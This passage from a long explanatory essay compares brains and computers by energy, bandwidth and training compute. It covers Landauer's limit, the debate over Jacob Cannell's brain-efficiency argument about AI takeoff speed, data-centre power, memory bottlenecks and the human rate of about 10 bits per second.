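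The minimum energy needed to erase a bit rules out some claims about the brain. Wolpert thinks this limit is a strong concern for anyone who believes that replicating the brain's computation takes much more than 10^22 FLOP/s. The Blue Brain figures imply 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s. A brain would need about 1,300 watts to do that much computation, even if it erased only one bit per FLOP. So most of that arithmetic must come from the way the computer simulates neurons, unless brains erase almost no bits when they compute.

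In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi extend the limit from erasing to learning. For a system that keeps reusing the same memory, they derive

ΔI ≤ Q / (kT ln 2)

where ΔI is the number of bits the system learns about the structure of its environment and Q is the heat it gives off while learning them. This is a very loose constraint. Suppose a person stores 10^15 bits over a lifetime, roughly five for each of 2 × 10^14 synapses. The formula requires 3 microjoules for that, while the person's brain uses some 4 × 10^10 joules in 64 years. Even this tiny minimum disappears if someone supplies the system with blank memory and does not count the energy that went into blanking it, because a machine can copy data into empty memory with almost no loss. Takahashi and Hayashi themselves call such limits conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware.

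Real hardware needs more energy for two mundane reasons, errors and wires. Heat keeps electrons in motion, and now and then it will flip a bit by accident. If an energy barrier E separates a 0 from a 1, the chance of this at each step is roughly

p ≈ e^(−E/kT)

In a chip with 10^10 transistors that each switch 10^9 times a second, heat has 10^19 chances every second to flip a bit by mistake. Keeping errors down to one every twelve days requires an energy barrier between a bit's two states of about 58 kT, or 1.5 electronvolts at room temperature. That is around 80 times the Landauer minimum, and an ordinary chip turns all of it into heat when the bit changes.

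Wires usually use more energy than switches. Sending a bit one millimetre across a chip takes 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). Fetching two 8-bit numbers from a millimetre away would therefore take at least 160 femtojoules, slightly more than the Rubin data centre uses for the whole operation. Chip designers can reach figures as low as Rubin's only by keeping numbers very close to the arithmetic units and reusing each one many times.

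### Cannell's argument for a slower takeoff

Jacob Cannell has based an argument about AI risk on energy limits like these. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that a self-improving AI could kill everyone, claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude short of the limits of energy efficiency. If so, hardware could still improve a millionfold after AI matched human ability, and an AI that designed its own chips might make those gains quickly. The result could be a fast "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that hardware has no such room to improve.

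Cannell adds up the least energy that a machine built like a brain could use:

1. A synapse handles a signal as a quantity, not as a 0 or 1. A quantity made of many separate charges is only as precise as their random noise allows, and 8 bits of precision takes about 100,000 charges. For 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic operations a second, this comes to 0.1 to 1 watt.
2. A wire, Cannell argues, behaves like a row of tiles about a nanometre long, and passing a bit from each tile to the next costs about as much as a reliable switch. That adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain's axons and dendrites.
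3. Cannell takes the brain's actual budget to be 10 watts, so it is within about a factor of ten of the minimum.

The same reasoning puts the graphics chips of 2021 within a factor of 10 to 100 of their limits. Cannell infers that machines will match brains only when chips have made most of the improvement they can, which leaves little further improvement to drive a sudden takeoff.

In Cannell's account, a machine already near the energy minimum can run faster only by using more power. A brain-like circuit that uses 10 watts at 1,000 steps a second would use 10 kilowatts at a million steps and 10 megawatts at a billion. Cannell thinks this is why brains evolved to be slow. Ten megawatts would be too much for a brain but not for a data centre, since NVIDIA's example data centre draws ten times as much.

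These energy needs don't make AI impractical, and Cannell does not say they do. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that once people knew how brains learn, 1,000 chips could run 1,000 brain-sized agents at about a kilowatt each. It adds that the world could support billions of them without dramatically increasing its power production. That holds for one billion, which would take only 5% of the energy humanity uses, but eight billion would take 40%, which seems like a dramatic increase.

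### The prize and the objections

In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking Cannell's claims, and the contest drew over 100 technical comments. The comments mainly weakened the step about wires in Cannell's argument.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by a blogger who writes as DaemonicSigil, points out that physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. DaemonicSigil also objects that although a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, a suitable machine could recover most of that energy and would have to dissipate only kT ln 2. Cannell's charge-counting applies to analog synapses, but a digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts instead of about 6,000.

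Cannell answered that the claim was only ever about conventional computers, which cannot recover that energy, and conceded that the wording should have made this clear more consistently. The concession matters because a limit that follows from how people currently build chips, unlike one that follows from thermodynamics, will hold only until a human or machine builds them differently.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, disputed the wire figure even for ordinary metal wires. *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* starts from the fact that transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, whereas a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the noise in a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both because it is simple. The energy a wire loses grows with the square of the voltage:

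E ≈ C V²

where C is the wire's capacitance, the charge it takes up per volt. Using 700 times the necessary voltage therefore wastes about 500,000 times the necessary energy. Byrnes lists ways to avoid this, such as minute converters that step the voltage up at each transistor, or mechanical switches that respond to much lower voltages. Some have worked in the laboratory, but Byrnes isn't holding out much hope of seeing them in commercial chips soon.

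Byrnes also rejects the tile model. When the voltage rises at one end of a short wire, it rises at almost the same time along the whole wire, so the wire has no chain of separate bits to copy. Cannell had treated the model's close match with real chips as strong evidence for it, but the ordinary formula gives about the same loss at 500 millivolts.

The most convincing argument is a worked example from the winning comments, in which a one-watt signal travels through 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable and loses 0.906 watts as heat. By the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the cable could carry 160 billion bits a second. The loss is then about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times below the 10 femtojoules that critics took to be Cannell's floor. The example shows that this floor isn't a law of nature, though it doesn't show how to build a better processor,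 because a cable as thick as a thumb can't fit inside a chip.

Cannell's argument about cooling is also weak. *Brain Efficiency* calculates that a brain that could only radiate its heat would settle near the boiling point of water, and that one a tenth as wide would reach about 1,180 kelvin. But blood carries most of the heat away from a real brain, and engineers can do the same with water. A rack of 72 Rubin chips gives off roughly 150 kilowatts, which four litres of water a second can remove while warming by 10 °C. Cooling still limits how tightly designers can stack chips, but a computer doesn't have to be large enough to radiate all its heat from its surface.

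The contest had four winners, including Byrnes and DaemonicSigil. In the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel, who judged the entries as a self-described layman, wrote that he had gone from sympathizing with Cannell's view to being "much more skeptical", and called the tile model likely invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible and important, which seems right. Cannell makes a fair case that evolution did a good job with warm, wet, slow components, and this is compatible with Wolpert's view that those components are far from what physics allows.

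Even if Cannell were right about everything above, the conclusion about takeoff would need more support, because chip efficiency is only one of the things that could improve. Better software can make a machine more capable on the same hardware, and its owner can buy more chips. Cannell replies that brains are also close to the best possible software, but calls this argument softer and less quantitative. It rests mainly on vision and on Cannell's own record of predictions.

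Energy per operation may not matter much. A comment in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* argues that nothing important would change even if an AI needed 1,000 times the power of a brain to match a person. Such a machine would draw 20 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $14,000 a year, less than most salaries in rich countries, and it could work around the clock.

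### How much better hardware could get

Cannell cites an estimate by the engineers Ralph Cavin, Paolo Lugli and Victor Zhirnov for conventional chips at the end of their development. Such chips could hold 100 times as many transistors as chips from 2021 but would be only about three times as energy-efficient. A chip with three trillion transistors would use 10 kilowatts if they all ran at full speed, so designers would have to leave much of it switched off at any moment.

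*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates a higher ceiling for chips made with CMOS, the standard technology. It adds up the least energy a chip could lose in its transistors, in its wires and through leakage. Its central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time and over 300 times the Rubin data centre's peak 4-bit efficiency. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach that ceiling in the early 2040s. They would have passed the energy efficiency of a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s long before then, but would only just have matched that of a brain that performs 10^17.

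The recent record gives some reason to expect a slowdown sooner. If an H100 draws 700 watts and a Rubin chip draws 2,000, energy efficiency rose only about 1.4-fold at 16 bits in the four years between them, and threefold at 8 bits. Much of the progress has come from less precise arithmetic, and designers have little room to reduce precision further because they have already gone from 16 bits to 4.

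Some proposals would avoid these limits by changing how computers work. A reversible computer escapes Landauer's limit by never erasing information, and it recovers most of the energy it puts into each signal by charging its wires gradually. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss to roughly a tenth, but the same output then requires ten times as many chips. That is a bad trade at present, because chips are expensive relative to power. Cannell described the field as one researcher and some graduate students. It has since attracted at least one company, Vaire Computing, which in 2025 demonstrated a test chip that recovers part of its energy.

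Other designs borrow from the brain, which keeps each weight at the synapse that uses it and moves only the neurons' signals. There are about 10,000 times fewer signals than weights. An ordinary chip moves a model's weights from memory to the arithmetic units. Cannell calculates that moving 10^15 bits of weights three centimetres takes 3,000 joules, so doing this 100 times a second would use 300 kilowatts. AI companies lower their costs by using each weight for many conversations each time they fetch it from memory. With 1,000 copies of a model running together, the 300 kilowatts come to 300 watts per copy.

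In-memory hardware does the arithmetic where the weights are stored, as a brain does. Neuromorphic hardware imitates neurons more closely, and often computes only when a simulated neuron fires. Chiel and colleagues describe Intel's Loihi 2 chip, which works this way, and SpiNNcloud's machines, in which many cores simulate neurons without waiting for a common clock. They argue that an ordinary AI chip's energy use grows with the square of the number of neurons in a network, because the chip multiplies every input by every weight, while a brain's energy use grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The brain's advantage comes from having few of the possible connections and from most neurons being silent most of the time.

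Measured efficiencies are good, but far below the brain's if the higher estimates of its speed are right. Intel reported in 2024 that Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, performs more than 1.5 × 10^13 8-bit operations per joule on conventional neural networks. In 2023, an IBM chip that computes with analog memory reached 1.24 × 10^13 operations per joule on speech recognition. Both are less than twice as efficient on this measure as a Rubin chip, whose 8-bit peak is almost 9 × 10^12. However, IBM's figure is for sustained performance, and its chip was made with older manufacturing technology.

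In a 2023 test, IBM's NorthPole chip, which keeps all its weights next to its arithmetic units, classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip of similar manufacturing technology. But NorthPole holds only about 200 megabytes, so a model with 10^14 synapses would need about half a million chips at one byte per synapse.

### Whether the electricity runs out

Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. According to Sharma, the International Energy Agency expects them to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 108 gigawatts. The 2030 figure is around 3% of the electricity the world generates today.

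The trend in AI chips points to far more power than the agency forecasts. By the estimate in the previous section, the world's AI data centres have about 34 gigawatts of capacity. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year while efficiency improves by 40% a year, the power supply has to grow 1.8-fold a year. AI alone would then have about 350 gigawatts by the end of 2030, more than three times the agency's forecast for all the world's data centres combined. Either the agency has badly underestimated the build-up, or the growth in chips will slow within four years.

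Single sites are growing even faster. In March 2025 the most powerful AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity in one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, 300 megawatts would grow to about 1.3 gigawatts by now and 100 gigawatts in early 2032. A single site would then need about a twelfth of the United States' total generating capacity in 2022, so the trend surely won't last that long. Companies could spread the work over several sites, which would ease the strain on any one local grid but use no less power.

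At today's prices, electricity is a minor cost compared with hardware. The hardware in Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 300 megawatts of power costs $210 million a year, or 3% of the hardware cost. Even if the price of power doubled, a company that had paid for such a machine would still run it.

Power supply is more likely to slow things down, because power stations and grid connections can take years to build. If the power available to AI could grow by only 20% a year while efficiency kept improving by 40%, computing capacity would grow 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, machines would then match the computing power of eight billion people in late 2035 instead of at the end of 2031. If the power supply didn't grow and owners replaced old chips with new ones to save energy, the date would be 2040. Existing chips average about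 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, so replacing them all with Rubin chips would triple total computing capacity without using more power.

Whether energy prevents machines from matching people depends on how many machines are needed. Energy never rules out a single machine, since matching one person takes 100 kilowatts even at 10^17 FLOP/s per brain and the cautious 10^12 FLOP per joule. The table gives the power needed to match eight billion people at three efficiencies: the sustained 10^12 FLOP per joule, the Rubin data centre's 8-bit peak, and the ceiling that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate for 4-bit arithmetic.

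| FLOP/s per brain | Sustained today | Rubin peak | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 80 GW | 11 GW | 17 MW |
| 10^15 | 8 TW | 1.1 TW | 1.7 GW |
| 10^17 | 800 TW | 110 TW | 170 GW |

If each human brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, today's chips could not match all human brains combined, because by either of today's figures they would need far more power than humanity uses. Chips near the estimated efficiency ceiling could do it with about a seventh of the generating capacity the United States had in 2022. Progress would then depend much more on better chip design than on more generating capacity.

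## How far bandwidth limits machines and people

Even a chip with all the power it needs can spend most of its time idle, because its arithmetic units use numbers faster than its memory can supply them. People have a mismatch too, since their eyes alone take in far more information than their behavior reflects.

### Why arithmetic units wait for data

Arithmetic units are so small that thousands fit on one chip, but a large model's parameters do not fit, because memory built into a processor takes up much more area per bit than ordinary memory. The parameters therefore sit in separate memory chips next to the processor and reach it through a limited number of wires. Designers have found it easier to add arithmetic units than wires. Between the H100 and the Rubin chip, peak 8-bit speed rose about ninefold, but memory bandwidth rose less than sixfold.

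Consider a model with 10^14 parameters of one byte each, or one for every synapse on the lower count. Suppose it uses all of them at every step, where a step produces one token, and that it runs on a chip that reads 22 terabytes a second, slightly faster than a Rubin. Reading the parameters once takes

10^14 bytes ÷ (2.2 × 10^13 bytes per second) ≈ 4.5 seconds

The arithmetic takes far less time. At two FLOP per parameter, a step takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which a Rubin can do in 11 milliseconds at its peak 8-bit speed. Its arithmetic units would be idle 99.7% of the time. A twenty-word sentence would take about two minutes.

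The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip uses each parameter for many conversations every time it fetches it. With 400 conversations, the arithmetic takes about as long as reading the parameters, so the chip produces 400 tokens in the time it previously took to produce one. But each conversation still gets only one token every 4.5 seconds.

Bandwidth also explains why language models read faster than they write. A model can process all the words of a supplied text as a batch, but it has to write one word at a time because each word depends on the ones before it. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models can take in several books in seconds, but no model writes at that speed. Engineers can narrow the gap by having a small model guess the next few words and the large model check all the guesses in one pass, which typically makes writing two or three times faster.

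Batching is less useful for long texts. Conversations can share a model's parameters, but each needs its own record of the preceding text. For Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, this record takes up about a third of a megabyte per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 33 gigabytes, and 400 of them need 13 terabytes. At every step, the chips have to read all of these records and the parameters, which take up only 70 gigabytes at one byte each. At that length, adding more conversations to the batch hardly improves efficiency.

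Another remedy is a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. If the model in the example used the same fraction, one step would take 0.15 seconds instead of 4.5. However, different conversations use different parameters, so a large batch needs most of them anyway. To use each parameter 400 times per fetch, the chip would have to handle about 12,500 conversations at once.

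Brains are sparser still. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, a brain with 10^14 synapses uses 10^13 to 10^14 of them per second. A machine that fetched only the weights it needed, at one byte each, would need the bandwidth of one to five chips to keep up, while one that read every weight 100 times a second would need about 450. Real machines are closer to the higher figure, because memory delivers data in blocks of 32 bytes or more, and fetching single bytes from scattered places wastes most of each block. The brain avoids this problem because its weights stay in its synapses and don't have to be fetched.

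### What linking chips can do

The example model needs about 350 chips just to hold its parameters, and each chip can read its share in 13 milliseconds. More chips would shorten the read time, but a model works through its layers in order, and the chips have to combine their results before starting the next layer. Each exchange takes a few microseconds, however little data it involves. The table assumes 100 layers, two exchanges per layer and 5 microseconds per exchange.

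| Chips | Reading | Exchanges | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 13 ms | 1 ms | 71 |
| 3,500 | 1.3 ms | 1 ms | 435 |
| 35,000 | 0.13 ms | 1 ms | 885 |

The first tenfold increase in chips makes the model six times faster, and the next only doubles its speed. The real gain would be smaller, because chips take longer to exchange data when there are more of them.

Different hardware can almost eliminate the reading time. Cerebras, an American company, makes processors the size of a dinner plate, with 44 gigabytes of memory right beside the arithmetic units. Each can read its entire memory in about two microseconds. But a brain-sized model would need almost 2,300 of them and would spend nearly all its time exchanging data between them. So memory bandwidth doesn't prevent a brain-sized model from running quickly, but it makes doing so expensive. Without faster links, a dense model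 with this many layers could not run much beyond a thousand steps a second.

Training has a different bottleneck. Developers already have the text, so they can process millions of tokens together and keep the arithmetic units busy. But each batch has to start from the parameters updated by the previous one. Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns from each update, so larger training runs need more updates in sequence.

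In 2024, Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated for Epoch AI how large a three-month training run could get with the hardware of the time. They found that efficiency would start to fall at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because chips would spend more and more of their time moving data. At about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, a limit they call the latency wall, unavoidable delays would fill the whole three months and extra chips would not help.

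A rough calculation shows where such a wall comes from. By common rules of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and a developer uses 20 tokens per parameter. A run of 10^31 FLOP would then train about 3 × 10^14 parameters on 6 × 10^15 tokens. In batches of 60 million tokens, that is 100 million updates, which leaves 80 milliseconds for each. If the model has 300 layers and each update runs forwards and backwards through them, each layer gets about 130 microseconds per pass. In that time, thousands of chips must do their arithmetic and exchange results, perhaps several times.

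The largest known training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Genewein and colleagues report that the largest runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that pace, they would start to lose efficiency in 2028 and hit the latency wall in 2033. Both dates are uncertain, because faster links, larger batches or models with fewer and wider layers would allow larger runs, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought that better links alone would raise the limits a hundredfold at most. The wall applies only to training one model and doesn't limit how many copies of it the owner can run afterwards.

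### Comparing brains and computers by communication

If moving data is often the bottleneck, FLOP/s may be the wrong unit for comparing brains with machines. One alternative is traversed edges per second (TEPS). In mathematics, a graph is a set of points joined by lines called edges. The Graph 500 benchmark gives a supercomputer an enormous graph and measures how many edges it can follow per second. This takes very little arithmetic but requires fetching a lot of data from unpredictable places.

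In 2015 the research group AI Impacts estimated how many traversed edges per second (TEPS) the brain performs. It treated neurons as points and synapses as edges, and counted one traversal each time a spike arrived at a synapse. Using 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second per neuron, it estimated 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best supercomputer of the time, Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of that range.

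In November 2025, a cluster of 8,192 H100 chips took first place in the Graph 500 ranking with 4.1 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS), or about 5 × 10^10 per chip. At that rate, matching one brain takes between 360 and 12,800 H100s. In arithmetic, a single H100 matches a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s. The brain therefore compares much better on communication than on arithmetic. However, the benchmark is difficult for computers because the path through the graph can't be predicted. Engineers who run a neural network know its layout in advance and can place the data to suit it.

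Carlsmith discusses the communication method, which estimates a system's FLOP/s from its ability to send information. That ability is evidence of how much computing the system can usefully do, since extra arithmetic is wasted if the results cannot get to where they are needed. AI Impacts noted that the best computers performed about 500 FLOP for every graph edge they traversed. If the same ratio holds for the brain, it performs roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

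That ratio depends on the choice of computers. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 cluster has a peak of about 20,000 FLOP per traversed edge. Using that figure would raise the 2015 estimate for the brain to between 4 × 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP/s, solely because the computer is different. Chip designers chose the balance between arithmetic and communication to suit silicon and their customers, and there is no reason to expect the brain to have evolved the same balance. The TEPS figure is useful for comparing communication directly, but we learn little from converting it to FLOP/s.

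### Ten bits a second

For people, the tightest bandwidth limit seems to be between thinking and acting. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements of human performance spanning most of a century and concluded that people take in information, decide and act at about 10 bits per second.

Their unit comes from Claude Shannon's information theory. If a person might do any of several things next, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, an observer's uncertainty is the entropy

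H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A choice between two equally likely actions conveys one bit of information, and a choice among 1,024 conveys ten. A predictable action conveys almost none. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task, so a typist adds no information by pressing the right key slightly harder or by yawning.

A fast typist copies 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is

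2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The typist's fingers might be what limits this, so Zheng and Meister also looked at a task that separates seeing from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. Tommy Cherry inspected a cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it in a record time. A cube has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or about 2^65. (Zheng and Meister print the exponent as 16, but their logarithm is the right one.) Cherry therefore took in

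65 bits ÷ 5.5 s ≈ 11.8 bits/s

Other activities in their survey give similar rates.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Responding to one of several lights | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

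"About 10" is a rough figure, since the highest rate here is ten times the lowest. Zheng and Meister say the figure for speech is too high because it includes much of the redundancy in language.

A single cone, one of the eye's colour receptors, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye have a capacity of 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister describes the brain as sifting a billion bits every second to find the ten it will use. Zheng and Meister call the ratio of these two rates, 10^8, the "sifting number".

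In calculating the sifting number, Zheng and Meister remove the redundancy from typing but add up the cones' signals as if each cone carried independent information, even though neighbouring cones mostly receive similar light. By their own estimate, the optic nerve carries at most 10^8 bits per second, which would lower the ratio to 10^7. That gap is still huge, and nobody has a good explanation for it.

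Muscles do not seem to set the limit. Blindfolded cubers spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it, which would be odd if their hands were much slower than their eyes. Typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, although the finger movements are no harder. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how briefly people saw it, and measured how accurately they responded. They estimated that cognitive control, the ability to select and prioritise information, has a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits per second.

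### What the figure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Sauerbrei accepted their argument for conscious tasks, calling it "pretty airtight". In 2025 Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

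Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in the matter, offers a number for posture. It takes 14 major groups of joints, allows each 10 positions and samples them 10 times a second:

14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

This calculation assumes that every position is equally likely at every moment, a mistake that Zheng and Meister avoid with the typist. A knee that was bent a tenth of a second ago is probably still bent, and allowing for this would lower the figure considerably. But the body has more than 200 ways of moving, many of which people control very finely, and counting those would raise it. The right measure would count only the corrections that keep someone upright, which the figure of 465 bits per second doesn't measure.

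Zheng and Meister's paper discusses unconscious processing, but mainly as a way of learning from the environment. It cites an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw a 40-degree range of orientations instead of 180, so even if their brains learned this perfectly, they took in only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This is a good answer to people who think the brain unconsciously absorbs everything it sees, but it doesn't answer Sauerbrei, who was talking about control of the body. The paper's rule that only task-relevant differences count is more relevant, but staying upright is also a task, and it depends on small differences in muscle tension.

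Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, suggests a better way to reconcile the two sides, which is to read the 10 bits per second as a measure of how quickly people make high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn a few times a second. Each turn also involves gripping, balancing forces and correcting by touch, but trained movement programs, the spinal cord and the mechanics of the cube handle most of this. On this reading, Sauerbrei is right that the nervous system as a whole processes far more than 10 bits per second, and Zheng and Meister are right about the rate of choices.

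Even as a rate of choices, the figure is a poor measure of how much thinking goes into them. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing among 35 legal moves produces about five bits, or 0.03 bits per second. A mathematician who takes a year to find out whether a conjecture is true produces a one-bit answer. Neither is thinking less than a typist, who produces far more bits per second. Similarly, a program that recognises images may perform billions of operations to produce a ten-bit label. The bit rate is therefore not evidence of how much a brain computes or how good its ideas are.

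Bandwidth does limit how fast people can communicate and react, and machines are well ahead in both. A language model that writes 100 words a second produces about 500 bits per second, by the method Zheng and Meister use for a typist. Organisers of video game matches between people and machines in StarCraft have had to restrict the machines to a rate of actions that people can sustain. Zheng and Meister expect that roads will one day suit machines that process kilobits per second, and that people should then stay off those roads.

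People are also limited to one line of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although the brain has billions of neurons that could in principle examine many at once. "If we could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel", Meister told Scientific American, the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller. Batching gives machines this ability, and the memory bottleneck makes it wasteful for a chip to work on only one thing at a time.

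### Could people get a faster connection?

Elon Musk has said that the long-term purpose of his company Neuralink is to connect brains to computers at high bandwidth, so that people can live in symbiosis with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

Existing devices cannot test this prediction, because they are slower than healthy hands and voices. One implant decoded a paralysed person's intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. Another decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second by the same conversion. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointed at targets at about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse, but at less than 0.5 with the brain-computer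 interface. Even these rates are valuable to someone who cannot move or speak.

Jiang expects better implants to bring gains at first, by reducing errors and bypassing damaged nerves, and then diminishing returns. An implant with more electrodes picks up more brain activity, including words a person considered and rejected, but the person still has to choose which words to send. Jiang acknowledges that there may be a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that existing experiments miss, since they all measure behaviour expressed through the body. There is no evidence of such a stream so far, but if it exists, an implant could give people part of the machines' advantage.

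### The embodiment factor

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, thinks this narrow channel is what makes human intelligence distinctive. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defines an intelligence's embodiment factor as

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication bandwidth

An intelligence with a high factor can share only a tiny part of what it computes, so it is largely confined to its own body. One with a very low factor shares nearly everything, and Lawrence says it is arguably no longer distinct from the others it communicates with. Dividing computing speed by communication speed, he gets a factor of 10^16 for a person (10^18 FLOP/s over about 100 bits per second) and 10 for a desktop computer (10^10 FLOP/s over 10^9 bits per second).

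Both figures are different today. The table adds rows for a person, at 10^15 FLOP/s and 10 bits per second, and for a Rubin chip, at its peak 8-bit speed with a network link of 1.6 terabits per second. The last row is for the brain-sized model from earlier in this section, running on 350 chips and communicating only by writing text, at about four bits per token.

| System | FLOP/s | Bits per second | Embodiment factor |
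|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer (Lawrence) | 10^10 | 10^9 | 10 |
| Person (Lawrence) | 10^18 | 100 | 10^16 |
| Rubin chip on a network | 1.75 × 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^4 |
| Person, recalculated | 10^15 | 10 | 10^14 |
| Brain-sized model writing text | 1.4 × 10^16 | 280 | 5 × 10^13 |

The machine's embodiment factor has risen about a thousandfold since 2017, because arithmetic has improved faster than network links. The person's has fallen a hundredfold, but only because the calculation uses different inputs. The gap between them has narrowed from a factor of about 10^15 to about 10^10. But a brain-sized model that writes text for a reader has about the same embodiment factor as a person, so the factor depends on the communication channel as much as on the kind of mind.

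Lawrence compares a person to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle tyres, which needs extraordinary control to put any of its power on the road. People cannot send each other their thoughts in full, so each person builds an internal model of the world and everyone in it to work out which few bits are worth sending. In an example Lawrence takes from the screenwriter Beau Willimon, a man whose partner's mother is seriously ill comes home, finds his partner sitting in silence, and goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she realises that he knows, and she bursts into tears. Very little information passes between them, but it means a great deal because they understand each other so well.

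Lawrence is surely right that a narrow channel rewards people who understand each other, but it is less clear that the channel produces that understanding. A cat has a sizeable brain and can tell other cats very little, so its embodiment factor must also be very high, but cats have not developed deep abstractions. Something else must explain why people have, and machines may be able to have it too.

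Genewein and colleagues accept that limited bandwidth might be an advantage "to some degree", because machines without that limit may not form deep abstractions. They reply that training on human data already seems to give models some ability to reason with human concepts, but they are unsure whether this is enough.

One can add to their reply that people created those concepts under the pressure Lawrence describes and then wrote them down, so a machine can learn them without having been under the same pressure. A model also faces some pressure of its own if it has far fewer parameters than its training text has words, because it cannot memorise most of that text and has to find patterns in it. The machine may still not learn everything that the man with the kettle knows from having lived with someone, but what it lacked would be experience, which a slower connection would not supply.

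The narrow channel therefore looks more like a difference than a human advantage. If intelligent systems do need one to form good abstractions, engineers could easily build it in by making the parts of a system communicate in short messages or by training the system to describe what it knows in few words. They could then remove the restriction whenever speed mattered more, while people cannot remove their own limit of 10 bits per second.

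## How much computation and data learning takes

The largest language models can take in far more text than any person could read, and they seem to need it. People have long taken this as a sign that brains learn better. The size of the brain's lead depends on whether one measures learning in operations, words or joules of energy.

### Thirty years of thinking

At 10^15 FLOP/s, the upper end of Carlsmith's synapse count, a brain that has run for 30 years, or about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, has performed

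10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^8 s ≈ 10^24 FLOP

A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their 16-bit peak could do that much arithmetic in a month.

The leading developers now use more than this to train a model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. The figure comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, quotes Kaplan as saying that many of the models used "considerably less", and adds that the total includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, because the figure applies only to "most" of the models. xAI's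 Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| FLOP/s per brain | FLOP in 30 years | Size of a 10^26 FLOP training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 10,000 times a person's total |
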